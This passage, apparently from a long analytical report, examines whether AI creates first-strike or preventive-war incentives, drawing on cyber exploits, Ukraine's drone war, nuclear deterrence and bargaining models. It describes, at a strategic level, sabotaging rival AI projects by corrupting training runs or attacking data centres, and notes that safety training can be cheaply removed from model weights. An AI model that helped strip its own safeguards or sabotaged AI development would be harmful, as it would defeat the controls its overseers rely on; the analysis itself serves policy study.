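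In cyber war, an attacker uses an error in the enemy's software to spy on its systems or disable them. The attack works until the defender repairs the error, and using the error may alert the defender. AI can find such errors faster and in larger numbers. Brett Leatherman, an assistant director of the FBI, said that AI shortens the time between breaking into a network and doing damage (FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025)).

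Defenders can use AI too, so it may not favour whoever strikes first. Lonergan expects AI to increase the speed and scale of both attack and defence. Weisiger thinks AI is most likely to outperform people in cyber war, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Russia has had strong reasons to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but has not shut the country down. Militaries also keep some critical systems disconnected from outside networks, and Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AI to reach them.

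A cyber attack on command systems mostly widens the range of possible outcomes. If it works, the enemy may be unable to coordinate its forces, but if the enemy has quietly fixed the flaw it exploits, the attacker may have started a war without the advantage it expected. A leader who dislikes risk should find this less attractive than a smaller but reliable gain.

A temporary weakness in an opponent's defenses can still give a government a preventive motive to attack soon. Suppose that A's secret access to B's networks raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, whichever side attacks, until B changes its systems next year. If A's losses from fighting equal 0.15 of the stake, war is worth 0.55 to it now and 0.35 next year. B could keep the peace by giving A slightly more than 0.55, but after the repair it would have a reason to demand some of that back. B may also make no offer because it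 does not know about the weakness, and A cannot prove the weakness exists without helping B repair it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the findings do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods.

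If a state secretly made the same discovery, it would gain less from attacking these systems as others replaced them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, a step that had been several years away. WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. A British official said about 70 percent of the country's internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

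The advantage would last longer against some military systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets security requirements for the most sensitive American government systems, called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in systems that include military command and weapons. It warned that some components may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so their owners may have to replace the hardware (MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). American and British authorities had set a goal of finishing the wider transition by the start of 2031.

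Stealing encrypted data early gives an attacker a lasting advantage, because new encryption cannot protect copies already taken. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting such data in the hope of reading it later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other agencies said that recent AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

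Such a discovery gives a government a development lead, but not necessarily a first-strike advantage. A government that can read its enemy's messages may use them to plan an attack, but it may also learn that an attack is coming and prepare for it. The discovery favours striking first only if it helps an attacker more than a defender, for instance by letting the attacker disable the defender's communications in the first hour.

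### Doubt about one's own systems

Cyber war may discourage attacks because neither side can be sure that its own systems are clean. When something fails, a commander may not know whether the enemy or an ordinary fault caused it. Fearon thinks this uncertainty lowers confidence in almost any complex operation, offensive or defensive. He expects the effect to be "a mild force for peace" if both sides are about equally exposed, because starting a war becomes riskier.

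This doubt may hurt an attacker more than a defender, because a planned offensive usually needs more things to go right than holding a position does. Suppose an attack depends on ten systems, each with an independent 5 percent chance of failing because of a hidden intrusion. The chance that all ten work is about 60 percent. If a defender needs only three such systems, the chance that all three work is about 86 percent.

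Fearon makes an exception for the case where only one side's AI can both remove every enemy intrusion from its own networks and disable the enemy's command, communications and surveillance. That side's conventional forces could then become far more effective, at least for a short time. He does not know whether this is realistic, or whether a state could do it without its enemy noticing beforehand. He recommends backup communications and secure control systems in any case.

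Even with this exception, a stable deal may still exist if only A can blind its enemy, as in the last row of the earlier table. The danger is greater if both sides think they can blind the other, because that could leave no deal that both would keep.

Ukraine offers a partial test of blinding. In February 2026, Russian forces lost access to Starlink, the satellite internet service they had used to control some drones and communicate at the front. A Ukrainian corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, estimated that this made Russian drones 20 to 40 percent less effective, according to Re: Russia. Ukrainian attacks in the south then advanced 10 to 12 kilometres, but the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) attributes this more to better planning and strikes behind the front than to the loss of Starlink. Russia lost one important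 network while many others kept working, so this was far milder than the case Fearon had in mind.

### Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan's victory over Armenian forces in 2020 is a common example of new technology helping an attacker. In a 44-day war, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy armoured vehicles, recaptured parts of Nagorno-Karabakh and its surroundings, and forced Armenia to hand back other land that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. Fearon accepts that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it win.

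*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) disputes the broader lesson. It compares this war with the civil wars in Syria and Libya, focusing on large drones that can fly for many hours. It describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which whoever is exposed to enemy fire is likely to die. Drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and they need expensive support and trained crews. In these wars, drones worked well for skilled, well-equipped forces against much weaker ones, and less well against advanced air defences (Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare*).

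These findings are compatible with Fearon's. Azerbaijan gained from fielding the drones before Armenia had good defences against them. As with Germany's tanks in the 1930s, that does not show that either side gained much by attacking first. If Armenia had attacked first, it would still have faced the drones without good defences.

The war does support a limited version of the argument that AI favours striking first. A state that is well ahead may defeat a weaker neighbour before help or new weapons arrive. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones, and his doubts about easy victories mostly concern wars between advanced militaries. Calcara and colleagues add that an outside power may be able to restore the balance by giving the weaker side air defences, jammers and trained personnel, though these would have to arrive in time.

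### The drone battlefield in Ukraine

Fearon expects AI to help defenders on land because it makes firepower more accurate, and attackers have to cross open ground where defenders can see and hit them. Attackers can use better surveillance and weapons too, but Fearon sees no reason why these would help them suppress defenders more than they help defenders hit advancing troops.

The fighting in Ukraine has mostly supported his view. In May 2026, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, described a "kill zone" extending 15 to 25 kilometres from the front, where drones endanger any person or vehicle. Neither army could gather a large force within 30 kilometres of the front. Russia instead sent groups of one to three infantrymen to slip past Ukrainian positions on foot. By October the zone was still deepening, and in one sector Ukraine was supplying its infantry entirely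 by heavy drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine, Russia set stage for climax of Battle of Donbas* (2026).

Russian gains have nearly stopped. Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026) reports from the institute's data that Russia took about 4,850 square kilometres in 2025 but only about 120 in the first ten months of 2026. In November it made a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian losses that month at 68,104 killed or seriously wounded, or about 3,400 for each square kilometre gained (Fakty ICTV, *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року*, 2026). The casualty count comes from Russia's enemy, but even half as many would be a terrible loss for so little land.

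Ukraine has also shown that attacks can succeed. In Operation Vivaldi, near the city of Lyman, its drones cut Russian supply lines for weeks before infantry and armoured vehicles advanced in September 2026, while other units hit Russian drone pilots. Biletskyi said that by mid-October his forces had retaken about 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements. This partly answers Fearon's question about suppressing fire. Drones made the defence strong but helped an attacker weaken it, at least for a well-supplied elite corps in one sector.

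Weisiger's argument about counter-innovation fits the past two years of the war in Ukraine well. In early 2025, an elite Russian unit called Rubikon began using drones to attack Ukrainian supply routes, which helped Russia take the city of Pokrovsk after a 22-month campaign. By August, Ukraine was hunting Rubikon's drone operators, and the unit had become much less effective by early 2026. Ukraine then fielded longer-range drones and struck vehicles more than 100 kilometres behind the front. The Institute for the Study of War expected that advantage to last only until Russia adapted, and urged Ukraine's partners to help it move quickly. A short-lived lead can therefore give an army a reason to hurry even without the prospect of a breakthrough. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) warned against confusing Ukraine's tactical advantage in drones with a strategic breakthrough.

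This evidence is more relevant to the offence-defence balance than to first strikes. Both armies have had years to dig in, disperse and learn, so neither can expect to catch the other as unprepared as it might have been on the first day. Fighting at the front has shown that a prepared defender can survive accurate weapons and keep recovering, but it is not a test of what the same weapons would do to aircraft parked in the open or an army still in its barracks.

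The drone battlefield is also only a partial test of AI, because people still choose many of the targets and much of Ukraine's success comes from planning, training and production. But AI's role is growing. Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can recognize 64 categories of Russian equipment and attack after losing their radio signal, while Russia's V2U drones can pick targets without a link to an operator. Kasapoğlu argues in *Ukraine's Drone War* that sensors, data and commanders now work together so quickly that the fighting runs at machine speed. Even if that is true, the front still barely moves.

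### Escalation and false alarms

A strike can also achieve less than its planners expect because the victim escalates. The Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, studied this in 2026 with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* combines a survey of technology trends, expert interviews, an off-the-record workshop and scenarios of future wars.

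The workshop participants considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones, and ranked responses by how likely each was to escalate the conflict. They most preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers. They thought that setting off a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics would be highly escalatory, and politically unacceptable for NATO if it was repelling an attack over its own territory.

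The Atlantic Council concluded from an exercise with experts that an attack's target, damage and casualties matter more for escalation than whether the weapon uses AI. This is evidence against the idea that AI weapons are uniquely provocative. But the experts said, in a calm setting, what they thought NATO should do after an attack, so the exercise did not test whether a frightened government would strike first.

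The study's other main finding is that AI shortens the time for decisions, and that complex systems can fail in ways that are hard to tell apart from sabotage. In a crisis, this uncertainty could encourage attacks, although Fearon thinks it will discourage them. A government whose radar network fails may suspect that an attack has begun, and if it also believes that striking first gives a large advantage, it has a reason not to wait for an explanation. Lonergan adds that fast, autonomous weapons make it harder to reassure an enemy, who may doubt that anyone can call them off.

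The Atlantic Council developed three scenarios alongside a baseline. In "guarded opportunism", militaries keep the risks manageable with good cyber security and reliable power supplies, although hostile acts short of war become more dangerous. In "brave new world", which the Council considers less likely but more dangerous, states come to treat nuclear weapons that disable electronics as a legitimate answer to military AI. In "minority report", leaders overestimate what AI can soon do, and countries destabilize one another by racing for advantages that do not exist.

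The last scenario resembles Weisiger's view that the military pursuit of AI will be destabilizing only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Suppose striking first actually raises either side's chance of winning from 0.45 to only 0.55. With costs of 0.15 each, any deal that gives A a share between 0.40 and 0.60 would hold. If each government instead believes that striking first would give it a 0.7 chance of winning, they are in the third row of the earlier table, and no deal will satisfy both.

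## A lead in AI development as a reason for preventive war

A growing lead in AI could cause a preventive war if a rival prefers to fight while its odds are still tolerable. The argument consists of five claims:

1. One state may develop far more capable AI than its rivals.
2. Such a lead could give it a decisive strategic advantage, with lasting power over all its rivals.
3. Its rivals will see this coming.
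4. The leading state cannot convincingly promise to hold back once it has that power.
5. A rival may therefore attack before the lead becomes decisive.

Most writers on the subject cast the United States as the leader and China as the worried rival.

### How large the shift must be

Powell worked out how large a shift in power must be to cause a war between two states that know everything about each other. A and B divide benefits worth 1 every year, without end. This year A would win a war with probability *p*. From next year its chance is higher by Δ, and it stays there. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, but the war destroys a fraction *d* of it for good. (In the earlier model, *d* stood for B's own loss.)

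If B fights this year, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) a year. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole of this year's benefits. From next year A could get (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) a year by fighting, so it will accept nothing less, and at most 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) remains for B. A can promise more today, but B knows that A will go back on the promise once it is stronger. If B cares enough about the future, one good year makes little difference, and B attacks when

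Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, a shift of more than 0.25 in the chance of winning is enough to make B attack. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.8. B can expect 0.40 a year by fighting now. If it waits, A can insist on 0.64 and B keeps 0.36, so B attacks. If A's chance will rise only to 0.7, B keeps 0.44 by waiting, and there is no war.

| Share of the benefits that war destroys | Shift above which B attacks |
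|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 |

If the two sides start out evenly matched, A's chance can rise by at most 0.5. In this model, B will then never start a preventive war that destroys a third or more of the benefits.

A shift in power is also less likely to cause war if it is slow. In the example where A's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.8, B attacks only if it values next year's benefits at more than about 94 percent of this year's. If both sides value them at 97 percent and the jump will come next year, B attacks. But if the same rise takes ten years in equal steps, A can let B have everything until the rise is complete, and both do better than by fighting.

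In Powell's formula, war destroys the same share of the benefits before and after the shift. But a side with a decisive strategic advantage would almost certainly win and would lose little by fighting. A could then demand nearly everything, so B would have almost nothing to lose by fighting before the shift. Even if war now would destroy 80 percent of the benefits, an even chance of winning the rest would be worth 0.10 to B, more than the nearly zero it would get by waiting.

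B has much less reason to fight now if it can still destroy A's cities after the shift. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.9, but war would destroy half of the benefits whenever it came. After the shift, A can insist on only 0.45, which leaves B with 0.55, whereas fighting now is worth 0.25 to B. The case for preventive war therefore depends heavily on whether a lead in AI would protect its holder from retaliation. A government might also think nuclear war worse than submission, which a model about dividing benefits cannot represent.

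### Whether one state could pull far ahead

A lead in AI could grow because AI helps build better AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that a small American lead might compound into a much larger one. Coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this as arguably an early stage of the process.

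In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the AI gap between the major powers to stay too narrow for anyone to exploit. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models compete with Western ones despite American limits on chip exports. Theft could also keep the gap small. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who contributed another chapter, thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers and that other countries will therefore not be far behind.

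A country that steals AI models still needs chips to run them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that China has less computing power than the United States, so it might fall behind even with the same models. A lasting lead therefore seems more likely to come from chips than from ideas.

Better AI would also take time to change the balance of power. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories to build it and a military that can use it. This delay makes the shift more gradual, which reduces the danger of war in Powell's model. But it also gives a rival time to notice the lead while an attack could still stop the shift.

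### Whether a lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Hendrycks and the technology executives Schmidt and Wang, describes two levels of military dominance that advanced AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have its rivals at its mercy because it could escape nuclear retaliation. AI might make this possible by finding submarines in a "transparent ocean", locating every mobile missile launcher or making missile defence work. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage over another nuclear power.

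Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could provide a first strike that prevents nuclear retaliation. The attacker would have to destroy or disable submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. If the victim has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, there is almost a one in ten chance that at least one survives.

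Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, so Fearon does not see how AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. He draws on Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be impossible for any computer, and that decoys can make this harder.

A cyber attack on the systems that carry launch orders could disable many weapons at once, so the odds for each weapon may not be independent. Fearon answers that governments can disconnect most of these systems from outside networks and protect the rest with strong encryption and printed code tables. The damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

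Missile defence has a similar weakness, because a country can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. Fearon adds that a government could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy country. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, nuclear powers could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

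Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon thinks that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is no sensible way to choose between policies.

Fearon has the stronger argument about whether the state leading in AI would strike. Even if its AI had found a way to disarm the enemy, the government would have to risk its own cities on an untested plan. This is less reassuring for the rival, because the leading state might trust its AI enough to try.

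Wealth from AI would not let the leading country dictate terms to a nuclear power. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk. States without nuclear weapons have more to fear from a leader in AI, but they are also the least able to stop it.

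### What rivals believe

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, a war could start because a government believes otherwise. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another chapter in Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on how close AGI is, or what it can do, than on what leaders believe about it. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race decisively might feel as desperate as Japan's did in 1941. He therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. But the American government has fairly little influence on this debate compared with companies that promote AI's power to attract investment.

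Beliefs about AI could also make preventive war less likely. Mueller suggests that China may be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Rendall and colleagues think that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments cannot tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend. Spies can count missiles, but much of the progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. She argues that faster development would be safer if governments could follow it through published test results and signs of how much computing power each project uses. AGI itself could also help leaders predict how a rival would react to a threat.

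More openness would reduce the problem of private information but could make a commitment problem worse. If a state learns from good intelligence that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, it has a stronger case for attacking. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain made a series of concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and war became more likely as it grew more confident that it faced an enemy it was unwilling to satisfy.

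Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. A shorter wait leaves less time for misjudgements. It also makes the shift in power more abrupt, which makes war more likely in Powell's model.

A state's fear of losing its nuclear forces can be dangerous even if no one decides to start a war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in risky ways in its nuclear forces. A state that thinks a first strike could destroy its weapons has more reason to rely on machines to respond faster, for example by using them to detect an attack. But an AI warning system would have to learn from simulated data, because there are hardly any real nuclear attacks to learn from.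 Horowitz is writing about AI built for specific tasks, not AGI.

Horowitz adds that people often overestimate a new technology at first and so fail to look for its errors. A lead in AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if the leading state could not actually disarm its rival. The rival would only have to lose confidence in its own forces and trust its machines too much.

### Whether a rival would attack

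Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project if they think it threatens their survival. They could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, launch open cyberattacks on its data centres' cooling or power systems, and finally bomb the data centres. The project would be hard to protect, because putting a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and spies and hackers could still get in.

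This threat is meant to prevent a war. Hendrycks and colleagues call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If each side expects the other to wreck any bid for dominance, neither will make one. They recommend that states keep the standoff stable by making clear which actions would provoke which responses, building large data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection.

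In Powell's model, war settles the conflict for good. Sabotage does much less damage, so a state may be quicker to try it. But it only delays the rival's AI development, and each attack gives the rival a reason to retaliate.

Delaney breaks the argument into three conditions and gives rough odds for each. There is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, there is about a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or open attacks. If it does, there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that threats and sabotage will slow AI development by six months or more.

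That 25 percent is the chance that the standoff works, not the chance of war. The more dangerous case is that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. On Delaney's numbers, the chance of this is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent, though it need not lead to a full-scale war.

Delaney's main reason to expect an attack is that governments value their sovereignty above almost everything else, and China would not trust the United States to respect it. But China might fear escalation or expect to catch up by copying American models. It might also never find the right moment, because AI progress is gradual, unlike a nuclear strike, and the United States could keep enlarging its projects without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which flights over NATO territory would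 lead an ally to shoot, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's AI programme. But they do not rule out such a war, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

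Patell and Guest put Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end of opinion on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. A 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller and others lists six ways AI could cause the next big war and, according to its title, explains "why it probably won't". Mueller points out that hostility between states is common but war is rare, and he sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI. He worries more about small or secret attacks, which seem to take few resources and carry little risk but could escalate.

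The record of the nuclear age mostly supports those who doubt that a lead in AI would provoke a preventive war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that if the United States had to bear the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely, it might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. In the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it attacked neither country. These cases are only a partial guide to AI, because the Soviet Union and China stood to gain the power to retaliate, which is much less frightening than the power to dominate that a lead in AI might bring.

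The leader might also attack. Mueller notes that a state which already had AGI could use force to stop others from catching up.

### Bargains before anyone knows who will lead

States might find it easier to agree on how to share the benefits of AI while each could still lose the AI race. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win, and the winner could take 90 percent of what is at stake. Each expects half on average but will end up with either 90 percent or 10 percent. If leaders dislike risk, both would prefer an agreement that guarantees each state half.

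But the winner could still take 90 percent and would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Powell makes a similar point about disputes over something the two sides cannot divide. Both would do better to draw lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war, than to fight. But the loser may refuse to accept the result, just as arbitration achieves little if the losing party can still go to court.

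An early bargain therefore has to prevent a large lead from appearing, for instance by slowing both sides down. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack American AI projects would probably accept limits on its own projects in return for limits on American ones. Powell's work also suggests moving in small steps. He considers bargains over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. AI chips would be another example. States can keep making such concessions as long as each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. In the version of the model in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, a single shift has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make war certain.

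Each side would also need to know that the other was keeping its word. Brundage is fairly hopeful about this because few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could try to account for how most of a country's computing power is used. Vaynman and Volpe are much more pessimistic because civilian and military AI look almost the same. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see algorithms and data that reveal a country's military and commercial secrets.

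A limit on total computing power would avoid some of this difficulty, because inspectors would not have to know what each chip was doing. But as Brundage notes, better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, so one side could still pull ahead under the limit.

### Promises of restraint

If a lead cannot be prevented, the leading country could try to convince its rivals that it will not abuse its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest identify two main obstacles. A decisive advantage might far outweigh any penalty for breaking a promise. And even if today's leaders are sincere, they may change their minds or lose office before their country gains that advantage.

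Public promises are weak because foreign governments would have little power to punish a state that dominated them, and American voters might not object to a broken promise to an adversary. Spending money to prove good intentions would not help much either, because an aggressive government would be just as willing to spend it. Such a government would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it built up its lead.

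A more promising option is a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But a deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government might be politically impossible, and a country with a decisive advantage might take the chips back.

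The strongest option would be to make abuse impossible, for instance with AI that always refuses to help overpower another country. But developers do not yet know how to make models refuse requests reliably. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also cheaply undo much of its safety training. Rivals would also have to be sure that no secret model lacked the safeguard.

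More modest steps are available now. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over the use of force, but it would have to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover a first strike with AI weapons, which could be over sooner and involve no soldiers.

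Measures to reassure a rival look more useful once the rival's own uncertainty is taken into account. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that, if so, the United States will get one first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then destroy the rival's independence. The overall chance of losing its independence this way is 12.5 percent. If reassurance halves the last of the three figures, the overall chance falls to about 6 percent, which may be too low to justify risking a nuclear war. The United States may not have to keep its promise of restraint forever, because the rival might eventually catch up.

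Reassurance can conflict with defence. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable so that neither side can safely race for dominance, but this also makes them easier targets. Mueller suggests starting with measures that avoid this trade-off, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these dangers. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz cites this agreement as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding accidental war. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios.

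Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that none of the written statements released after the talks included this point.

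If a training run fails and the government suspects sabotage, it could use the incident channel to ask for an explanation before retaliating. Horowitz proposes something similar for military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid dangerous encounters. Human control over weapons would reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it would not stop one country from gaining a large lead in AI, and the people in control could still decide to use that lead against a rival.

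## Peace talks while a surprise attack remains possible

Enemies at war usually keep fighting while they negotiate, so each has to judge whether the other is using the talks to reach a settlement or to prepare its next attack. A wrong judgement does more harm when the first-strike advantage is larger.

Suppose that, in the earlier model, an equal settlement is worth 0.5 to B and continuing the war is worth 0.35, and that B lowers its guard to talk. If a surprise attack would then give A a 0.55 chance of winning, B's expected value after an attack is 0.30, and B should agree to talk unless it thinks the chance of a trick is above 75 percent. If an attack would give A a 0.7 chance, B's expected value after it is only 0.15, and the limit falls to 43 percent. Both limits assume that honest talks always end in a settlement. If they do so only half the time, and the war otherwise continues as before,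 the limits fall to 60 and 27 percent.

A country can protect itself against a surprise attack during peace talks by keeping its forces on alert. But an army can rarely stay on alert for long, as Israel knew in 1967, and the other side may think it is about to attack.

### Talks as cover

Japanese diplomats were still negotiating in Washington when Japan's fleet sailed for Pearl Harbor in November 1941, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded. The talks helped to hide the attack, but a deal could have prevented it, so even good evidence that Japan wanted a deal would not have shown that the United States was safe. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 also came during negotiations.

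Talks can also help a side's war effort more gradually, by giving it time to rest, recruit and rearm. *Words of War* covers 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, in which the two sides negotiated 189 times. Only 49 of those negotiations, about a quarter, directly ended the fighting. The book calls negotiations insincere if at least one side uses them for something other than reaching an agreement. Not all of the other 140 were insincere, since sincere talks can fail too.

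Min argues that the sincerity of talks depends mainly on news from the battlefield and outside pressure. Without that pressure, states seldom offer to talk, because the enemy may take the offer as a sign of weakness and fight harder. They mostly do so once battles have shown who is winning, and such talks tend to be sincere. Russia refused to negotiate with Japan until it had lost at Mukden and Tsushima in 1905. The first talks began when 95 percent of the war was over, and they produced a treaty within a month.

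Since 1945, mediators, international organizations and a general belief that states ought to negotiate have made talks less embarrassing to enter and harder to refuse, so even governments that intend to keep fighting negotiate. During the Falklands War of 1982, two failed rounds of talks took up more than half of the war while British reinforcements crossed the Atlantic. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, still worried that Argentina would drag out the negotiations until Britain found it hard to use force. In October 2022, Ukraine turned down a Russian call for talks and a ceasefire because it expected Russia to use the time to conscript soldiers and prepare an offensive. Russian sources later confirmed that this was the plan.

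This record is strong evidence against the assumption that talks carry little risk. AI could add to the risk by letting an army do more during a short delay. Two weeks might be enough to search an enemy's networks for weaknesses or to put new guidance software on thousands of drones. But the enemy can use the same two weeks to move its aircraft, repair its software and set out decoys, so the delay favours an attack only if the attacker can make better use of the time.

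### Proving strength without losing it

A side can get better peace terms by proving that it is stronger than its enemy believes. It can parade its tanks or publish its drone production figures and still use those weapons if the war continues. It cannot prove its strength by revealing a plan for a surprise attack, such as Japan's in 1904, or a flaw it has found in the enemy's software, because the enemy would then move its forces or fix the flaw.

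Suppose A appears to have a 0.5 chance of winning a war against B, but a secret capability raises it to 0.7. If war would cost each side 0.15 of the stake, A will accept no less than 0.55 of it, while B, unaware of the capability, will concede up to 0.65. They can still agree, but the range of deals acceptable to both has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.10. If the secret raises A's chance to 0.85, A will accept no less than 0.70, and no deal will satisfy both. If A proves that it has the capability, B repairs the weakness it exploits, and A's chance drops back to 0.5. A secret capability of this kind rules out a deal only if it adds more to A's chance of winning than the two sides' combined cost of war, which is 0.30 here.

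Very few secrets can be worth that much. The more realistic danger is that AI will shift more of a country's strength into software and access to networks, which the country cannot safely reveal, and so narrow the range of possible settlements in many disputes.

A government can try to show what it can do without revealing how. It might disable one minor target as a demonstration, or announce a discovery and withhold the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026. But companies then hurried to replace the vulnerable systems, so even an announcement without details can shorten the time a capability remains useful. A reputation for surprise may work better, because a country that has surprised its enemy several times can worry it without describing the next plan.

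### Waiting for a breakthrough

A government that expects better AI to break a painful deadlock does not feel stuck, so the conflict is not ripe for talks in Zartman's sense.

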